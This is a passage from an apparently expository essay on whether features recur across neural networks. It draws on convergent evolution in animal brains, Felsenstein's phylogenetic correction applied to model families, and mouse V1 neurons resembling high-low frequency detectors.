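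Homologous cells can be less alike than this. Zebrafish also have starburst cells, so the cell type is at least 400 million years old, but the zebrafish cells have only a weak preference for one direction. Yoshimatsu and Baden (2024), in *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity*, suggest that starburst cells may originally have had another function, though they note that technical limits could explain the weak responses. If they are right, finding the same component in two animals doesn't establish that it does the same thing in both, and the same caution applies to attention heads matched across networks.

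### Internal compasses

Many animals have neurons that track which way the head points. The leading model of these neurons is the ring attractor, a ring in which each neuron represents one heading. Neighbouring neurons excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so only one patch of the ring, called the bump, stays active. When the animal turns, signals about the turn move the bump around the ring. On a ring of eight neurons, a 45-degree turn moves it by one neuron. The bump stays in place when the animal stops turning, so the circuit can store a heading in the dark.

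In fruit flies, both the activity and the connections fit this model, and the neurons physically form a ring. In zebrafish, Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues found a bump of activity that rotates as the fish turns (*Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, 2023). However, the fly has three rings, two of which receive the signals that shift the bump, while the fish appears to use only one.

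For mammals, the only evidence is the activity of head-direction cells. These cells are spread over several brain regions, and *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that researchers have not yet been able to measure how they connect. Their combined activity seems to follow a ring-shaped path through the space of possible activations. The feature therefore recurs in insects, fish and mammals, and the computation probably does too, but it is not known whether the wiring recurs in mammals.

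Head direction circuits inherited from a common ancestor also vary. The fly and the locust have homologous circuits with different patterns of inhibition. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) simulated both in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*. Each circuit worked as a ring attractor, but the fly's responded faster to turns and the locust's tolerated more noise.

### The bird pallium and the mammalian cortex

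The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, much of it forms the neocortex, a sheet with six layers, while in birds it consists mostly of clusters of neurons. The pallium processes sensory information in three steps in both groups of animals. One group of excitatory neurons, which raise the activity of other neurons, receives signals from a relay called the thalamus. A second group integrates the signals, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. Harvey Karten described this resemblance in the 1960s and, as *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* recounts, proposed that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor.

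In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tested this by studying how the circuit develops in chicks, mice and geckos. They injected embryos with a chemical that marks cells formed at that time, then checked where those cells ended up. In the chick's main visual circuit, the neurons that receive input from the thalamus form first. In the mouse, other neurons form before the input-receiving neurons, and the integrating neurons form last. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic pallium. A single stem cell in the mouse can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the circuit, whereas the chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell.

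They then compared which genes were active in about 3,000 early neurons from each species. When they pooled the cells and sorted them by similarity, four of the six excitatory groups came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four inhibitory groups did. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits probably evolved separately but use inhibitory neurons that both lineages inherited. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compared the result to the wings of birds and bats.

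Two studies published the same year support the contrast between inhibitory and excitatory neurons. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* found that birds share most inhibitory types with mammals and reptiles, while excitatory types outside the hippocampal regions have diverged. It also found that gene activity in two bird regions, one at the top of the pallium and one lower down, becomes more similar late in development. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compared the DNA sequences that control genes and found that excitatory neurons vary in how similar they are between birds and mammals. The deep layers of the mammalian cortex most closely matched the mesopallium, a bird region that lies largely outside the three-step circuit.

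The conclusion depends on a disputed criterion. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues count circuits as homologous only if they develop in the same way, but an ancestral circuit could have survived while its development changed. They admit that their methods can't rule this out. Nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, and later work failed to confirm reports of one in fish, which favours separate origins.

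If they are right, the three-step wiring and its probable function recur at a coarse level, but the excitatory cells and the way the circuit forms do not. The equivalent in neural networks would be two models with the same circuit diagram whose matching components formed in a different order and from different precursors. Comparing the finished models would not reveal this difference.

### Does the problem determine the solution?

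When a design evolves repeatedly and independently, it suggests that few designs work, or at least that few are easy to reach. If 100 designs were equally likely, three independent lineages would all end up with the same one only once in 10,000 cases. A commenter on *Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, an online post that applies this idea to learned concepts, describes the convergence of wings and the physical laws that restrict how anything can fly as two sides of one phenomenon.

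The argument is stronger when a theory predicts the design. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* derived the circuit that stores a heading with the least disturbance from noise, and found that it matched data from insects. The study also shows that a whole family of circuits would make it equally easy to add up movements. This means that ease of adding, which earlier work had used to explain the wave-like pattern of activity in these circuits, can't account for the pattern on its own. Minimizing the effect of noise narrows the choice within that family, which a list of similar animals can't do.

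Several researchers have extended the argument to artificial networks. In *Brain-machine convergent evolution*, Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024) apply the term "convergent evolution" to parallels between networks and brains. Fu and colleagues used the term as the title of their study of number features. Jan Kirchner (2023), in *Jan's Shortform*, linked the universality hypothesis to neurons that respond to oriented patterns in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques.

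Kirchner concludes that broad principles recur while the details depend on anatomy, ancestry and environment, which is much closer to the weak version of universality than the strong one. He also lists structures that only some animals have, such as the orientation pinwheel, an arrangement in the visual cortex in which neurons with different preferred angles surround a central point. Others sometimes use his note to support more than he claims. Bereska and Gavves, for example, cite it as evidence for universality directly after defining the strong version.

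Animals also live in the same physical world, so their agreement may depend on that world as well as on the task. Chen and colleagues suggest that flies and mice may detect motion in similar ways because they see similar scenes. *Flies and humans share a motion estimation strategy* (Clark, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2014) likewise connects that strategy to the statistics of natural scenes. Agreement between two networks trained on the same photographs may also depend on those shared inputs, which overlap far more than the scenes two species see.

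### Species are not independent data points

Networks usually share more than their training data. Two runs that differ only in seed, for example, also share an architecture and an optimiser. Neither run inherits learned features from the other, so their similarities are not homologous. But they start from a similar state and change under the same pressures, so parallel evolution is a better comparison than the separate evolution of eyes in octopuses and vertebrates.

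Biologists have a standard way of handling related lineages. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), Joseph Felsenstein argued that species are not independent data points, because close relatives resemble each other through shared ancestry. Consider four invented species, where A and B are close relatives, and so are C and D:

| Species | Brain weight (grams) | Group size |
|---|---|---|
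| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 25 |
| D | 32 | 24 |

The correlation between brain weight and group size across the four species is 0.99, but it rests entirely on one evolutionary event, which might have had many causes. Felsenstein's solution was to analyse the differences that arose after each split in the family tree. Between A and B, the heavier brain goes with the smaller group, and the same is true of C and D. Brain weight and group size increase together only across the old split between the two pairs, by 20 grams and 20 animals. The full method also scales each difference by the time the lineages had to diverge.

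### Family trees of models

The same reasoning applies to a count of models that share a feature. Suppose researchers find a circuit in 20 models, five from each of four families. If *r* is the correlation between the results of two models from one family, a standard formula gives the number of independent results that *n* such models are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *n* = 5 and *r* = 0.8, this is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. The 20 models then count as fewer than five independent ones. This is why the consistent number-comparison circuit in the Qwen family is weak evidence about other models, however many sizes of Qwen have it.

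What agreement can establish depends on how the models are related:

| Relationship | What the models share | Closest biological case | What agreement can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned versions of one model | Learned weights | Homology | Fine-tuning left the feature in place |
| A model and another distilled from it | The first model's outputs | Genes passing between species | Imitating outputs can reproduce the feature |
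| Two seeds | Architecture, optimiser and data | Parallelism | The feature doesn't depend on the seed |
| Two architectures, same data | Data | Unrelated species in one habitat | The feature doesn't depend on one architecture |
| Separate architectures and data, no copying | The general kind of task | Convergence | The task itself favours the feature |

The simplest correction is to treat each family as one data point. A better one, following Felsenstein, is to compare closely related models that differ in a known way, such as two with the same architecture but different training texts. If the feature changes whenever the texts do, across several unrelated families, the texts are probably the cause.

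The family tree is harder to draw for models than for most animals. Fine-tuning produces branches, but distillation and shared data join them, as hybridization does in plants. Developers often keep their training data secret, and the web now contains a lot of text written by older models, so a new model can learn from its competitors without anyone planning it. Later versions of Felsenstein's method replace the differences with a table of how similar ancestry alone should make each pair of species. Researchers could make such a table for models from the weights, data and teachers that the models share. They would still need to estimate how much each link matters, which they could do with experiments like those of Li, Vu and colleagues on shared examples and tasks.

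### Replaying the tape

Biologists also disagree about how much convergence there is. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit about 500 million years old, and letting it run again. He thought small chance events would lead to a completely different outcome, almost certainly without anything like humans. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied those fossils, argued the opposite in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected many cases of convergence and concluded that evolution has few workable outcomes, so something like human intelligence was nearly inevitable.

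Gould and Conway Morris could both be right, because part of their dispute is about the level of description. Gould's argument is strongest for particular species, and Conway Morris's is strongest for general properties such as vision or intelligence.

The other difficulty is that a list of convergences omits the lineages that faced the same problem and didn't converge. A design that evolved in ten lineages looks inevitable if twelve lineages faced the problem, and exceptional if a thousand did. Camera eyes evolved several times, but most animal species are insects, which see well enough with compound eyes. The elephant's trunk evolved only once. Biologists often can't tell whether a lineage that lacks a trait failed to converge or never needed the trait, so they can rarely calculate the rate of convergence.

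Researchers can rerun evolution in fast-growing bacteria by freezing samples and restarting from them. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) studied twelve populations of *E. coli* that had started from nearly identical cells. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which none of the others had done by then. When they restarted evolution from frozen samples, the ability never evolved again from the original strain or from samples from the first 15,000 generations, but it did from some later ones, apparently because earlier chance mutations had made it possible.

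Networks are even easier to rerun, so researchers can count how often they fail to converge, as Zhong and colleagues did when most of their transformers failed a test of whether they arranged numbers in circles. Researchers could also repeat the bacterial experiment by restarting saved copies from the middle of training, each with a new order of examples, to find out when a network's solution becomes fixed.

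## Do brains and artificial networks share features?

A feature found in both a mouse's brain and an image classifier is better evidence of convergence than one found in two networks that differ only in their random seed, because the brain and the classifier have different origins and learned separately. They are not fully independent, though, because the design of convolutional networks borrows from models of the visual cortex.

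Another weakness of many known parallels is that biologists found the feature first. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Chris Olah listed Gabor filters, curve detectors, which monkeys also have, and neurons that respond to one particular person. Someone who knows what a brain contains can search a network until they find something similar. Finding a feature in a network before finding it in a brain avoids this problem, and Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Their candidate was the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine texture on one side and smoother patterns on the other.

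In the interview, Olah said that follow-up work had found these detectors in "rats or mice". Detailed evidence from mice, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026, is more complicated than his remark suggests.

### Images made for single neurons

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) studied V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Textbooks describe two main kinds of neuron in V1. A simple cell responds to an edge between light and dark at one position in its receptive field, the part of the visual field that affects the neuron. A complex cell responds to the edge anywhere in its receptive field. Earlier studies mostly used stripes or familiar objects, so they could find only the kinds of response that researchers had thought to look for.

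Ding and colleagues used a more open-ended search:

1. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of V1 neurons with a microscope.
2. Overnight, they trained four small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. The networks learned from the neurons' activity, not from labels for the objects in the photographs.
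3. For each neuron they wanted to test, they used the networks to construct the image that should excite it most. They then made 20 more images, as different from one another as possible, that should each produce at least 85% of that response.
4. On a later day, they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons.

The 20 images show which changes a neuron tolerates. For a simple cell they should be nearly identical, and for a complex cell they should contain the same stripes in shifted positions. Many V1 neurons fitted neither description. One part of their receptive field contained the same pattern in every image, while the other part contained a single texture shifted by different amounts.

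In the live recordings, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, less than the predicted 85%. The researchers also tested images that differed from the best image in random ways but were closer to it pixel by pixel. These produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, so the neurons tolerate particular changes rather than any small change.

To test the two-part description, Ding and colleagues built new images from a simple recipe:

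image = random piece of a texture (variable part) + piece of the best image (fixed part)

These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. Images with texture over the whole receptive field produced only 31%, so most of these neurons are not complex cells tuned to unusual textures. Both the fixed and variable parts of the best image contribute, since masking the fixed part reduced the response to 74% and masking the variable part reduced it to 33%.

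The variable part also preferred finer patterns (higher spatial frequencies) than the fixed part in 76.5% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons. Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may both use the feature to find boundaries.

### How close is the match?

The artificial and mouse neurons also behave similarly at boundaries. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* stresses that the artificial neurons are not boundary detectors, because a change of texture within a single object can activate them too. To study this in the mouse, Ding and colleagues replaced the birds and backgrounds in photographs with stripes of different widths, and used the fitted networks to predict which images would excite each neuron most. In those images, the variable part of the receptive field tended to line up with the finer stripes,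 whether they filled the bird or the background.

The experiment used four equally large sets of images of a striped bird on a striped background. The stripes differed between bird and background in width, in angle, in both or in neither. For 77.5% of neurons, the image that activated them most strongly had a difference in stripe width, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so their responses clearly depend on contrast in spatial frequency.

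It explains little of their response to ordinary photographs, however. The typical correlation between frequency and predicted response was −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the variable part. Squaring these shows that the frequency in either part accounts for no more than about 2% of the variation. The mouse neurons also differ from the artificial ones in other ways:

| | High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 | Two-part neurons in mouse V1 |
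|---|---|---|
| How common | Fifteen neurons in one layer | About three quarters of sampled neurons have the frequency bias |
| Does the exact pattern matter? | Apparently little, as long as the frequencies differ | Yes: random patches in the fixed part cut the response to 55% |
| Tolerance of shifts | Not part of the definition | Mostly in the variable part |
| Inputs | One group of high-frequency and one of low-frequency texture detectors | Unknown |

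The first row suggests that the criterion for the mouse is looser. A neuron counts towards the 76.5% if the typical frequency is higher in one part than in the other, even if frequency only slightly affects its response. The mouse neurons also don't form a clearly separate type, because their tolerance for variation ranged continuously from that of simple cells to that of complex cells. But they are not just blends of the two. Images that mixed a fixed pattern and a shifting texture over the whole receptive field activated them less than images that kept the pattern and texture in separate parts.

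The last row matters for circuits because several artificial networks share this arrangement of inputs. Ding and colleagues examined the wiring of V1, using a dataset in which researchers had recorded a mouse's neurons and then traced their connections with an electron microscope. In 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the sending one. The average increase was 0.16 on their scale, compared with 0.14 for nearby unconnected pairs. This fits the old idea that the cortex builds tolerant neurons from less tolerant ones. It doesn't show that the two-part neurons get their input from texture detectors, so the mouse study supports at most a shared feature, not a shared circuit.

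Researchers could make the comparison more direct by applying the same procedure to InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* already includes a set of deliberately varied images for one detector, all of which keep the contrast in frequency. Researchers would still need to measure whether the detector tolerates shifts on the high-frequency side and requires a fixed pattern on the low-frequency side.

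### Did the prediction come true?

The experiment was not designed to test the prediction. Ding, Tran and colleagues first summarised the project in *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2022). They described neurons that tolerate shifts in one part of the receptive field, and did not mention spatial frequency or detectors in artificial networks. This is an advantage, because they were presumably not looking for a match, but it also means that nobody had stated in advance how similar the neurons would have to be to count as one. If the part that tolerates shifts had preferred lower frequencies, someone might have compared the neurons to a different feature of InceptionV1.

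The 2020 essay reduces this worry because it named its candidate beforehand. However, the suggestion came from neuroscientists, who may already have had reasons to expect such neurons in animals. The two projects also had some contact, as Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the 2026 study, for discussing links with neuroscience.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the result would be if universality were false. Suppose universality gives an 80% chance of finding neurons like these. Finding them multiplies the odds in favour of universality by 80 if the chance would otherwise be 1%, but only doubles the odds if it would otherwise be 40%. The 40% figure seems more realistic. Ding and colleagues cite earlier evidence that mice use texture to separate objects from backgrounds, and that people often see the region with higher frequencies as the object. The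 cue was therefore already known, and an animal that uses it needs some neurons sensitive to it. The result is good evidence for a shared feature, but calling it "extremely strong" overstates it.

Another possible objection is that the images came from artificial networks, which might have produced the two-part pattern themselves. In the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026), co-author Alexander Ecker says that the predicted images are "not fantasies of our AI model". The controls largely support him:

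- The live neurons responded strongly to the two-part images.
- When the researchers simulated simple and complex cells, added noise and ran the whole procedure on them, they got back the images that textbooks would predict.
- A network with another architecture produced similar images.
- Electrical recordings from other mice gave similar scores for two-part structure.

The frequency preference is less certain than the two-part structure, because it comes from analysing the constructed images and the networks' predictions. A live test would vary only the frequency in each part.

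Ding and colleagues studied only mice. They consider it important to test other species, such as nonhuman primates, whose V1 is organised partly like that of mice but with important differences.

### Monkey neurons and human judgments

Most research on brains and networks compares whole sets of features instead of following one prediction. Mahner and colleagues had recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. For each of their 162 vision models, they predicted the activity there from a weighted sum of the model's 50 dimensions:

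predicted activity = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₀f₅₀

Here each f is a photograph's value on one dimension. The researchers fitted the weights on some photographs and tested them on others. Models whose dimensions recurred more often in other models predicted the monkeys' neurons better, with a correlation of 0.74.

Mahner and colleagues found the same for human judgments. People had picked the odd one out of three photographs of objects, and the correlation between a model's universality and its success in predicting their choices was 0.76. These correlations could partly reflect differences between whole models, since a narrowly trained model might be both unusual and bad at the task. The researchers therefore also split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted 42% of human choices and the other half 37%, while chance was 33%.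 The more universal half also predicted the monkeys' neurons better. This comparison is more convincing because both halves come from the same model, though even the more universal half predicted human choices only modestly.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticise this kind of evidence in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), arguing that a network can predict brain activity or behaviour well without working the way the brain does. As with the fur and dog-body detectors, the brain and the network may respond to different things that usually occur together. If a monkey neuron responds to a zebra's outline and a network's feature to its stripes, only an unusual image, such as a striped sofa, would reveal the difference. Bowers and colleagues therefore want experiments that vary one property at a time.

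A weighted sum of 50 dimensions might predict the neuron even if no single dimension resembles it. That would show that the model contains the relevant information, but not that it has the same feature. Mahner and colleagues' test on human judgments avoids this problem because it used the similarities between photographs directly, with no weights fitted to people's answers. But the test used ordinary photographs of objects, so it can't separate properties that usually occur together.

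There is evidence that such confusions are common. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings that most conventionally trained image networks rely more on texture than people do, and that some networks predict brain responses well for natural scenes but fail on synthetic images. It also notes that very different networks now predict brain data about equally well, especially when researchers fit many weights. This could mean that all the networks have learned the brain's features, or that the tests are too lenient to distinguish the networks.

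By this standard, the mouse study has an advantage over most comparisons. The researchers changed each part of the image separately and recorded the responses, so they have causal evidence about what drives the neurons. They did not compare these responses with an image classifier's responses to the same altered images, which would be the most direct test for a shared feature.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

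Bosch and colleagues accept that brains and networks have similar representations, but they dispute the explanation the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes, that all capable systems are approaching one best representation of reality. Their alternative takes its name from *Umwelt*, a term for the world as a particular organism perceives it (a bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red). On their account, a system's representations depend on its constraints, so two systems have similar representations where their constraints overlap. An animal's constraints include its senses, body, goals and energy supply, and a network's include its architecture, training data and objective.

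The two accounts make different predictions about features that a system doesn't share with others. If there is one best representation, these features are mostly errors or signs of incomplete learning, and they should differ haphazardly. If the constraints determine the representation, unshared features can be useful and should follow a pattern.

Bosch and colleagues argue that the differences follow patterns. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three, and some moths have visual neurons that help them navigate by the stars. People with similar eyes also differ. They represent familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones, and long experience with reading or with Pokémon characters can produce specialised brain regions. Networks have not always become more like brains as their performance improved, and they rarely predict a person's brain data as well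 as another person's data does.

This is a good case against complete convergence, but the examples vary in strength. Animals with unusual senses are weak evidence because a system can't represent light it doesn't detect, and the Platonic hypothesis is about systems with ample data and capacity. Differences between people with the same senses are more relevant. However, Bosch and colleagues also include differences between networks trained from different random seeds. A seed isn't a constraint that a network adapts to, so these differences fit better with the idea that several solutions are equally good.

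Their hypothesis, like other weak versions of universality, is also hard to refute. They allow that constraints that look different on the surface can overlap "on a deeper structural level," so researchers would need to specify the relevant constraints in advance to test it.

People took the photographs that vision models learn from, chose the labels and designed the tasks. Bosch and colleagues therefore suggest that studies may have mistaken one cluster of human-like systems for a universal pattern. This could explain a result from Mahner and colleagues, who examined nine models given extra training to match human similarity judgments. In eight of them, the training made the dimensions more universal. Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions capture structure that biological vision captures too. But if most of the 162 models already reflect human interests, making a model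 more human-like would also move it closer to the others.

The parallel with mice is harder to explain this way, because a mouse's visual system did not develop by looking at photographs that people chose. But it still doesn't show which of the two accounts is right. Mice and image classifiers both have to separate objects from backgrounds, so Bosch and colleagues would expect some agreement too.

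To separate the accounts, they propose training networks in much less human-centred conditions, such as on echolocation or smell, and checking whether these networks form clusters of their own. A smaller experiment could use the frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concedes that one could imagine artificial data on which these detectors would not form. Networks could be trained on pictures in which texture never changes at the edge of an object. If they recognised the objects but lacked the detectors, that would tie the feature to a regularity in the pictures rather than to vision in general.
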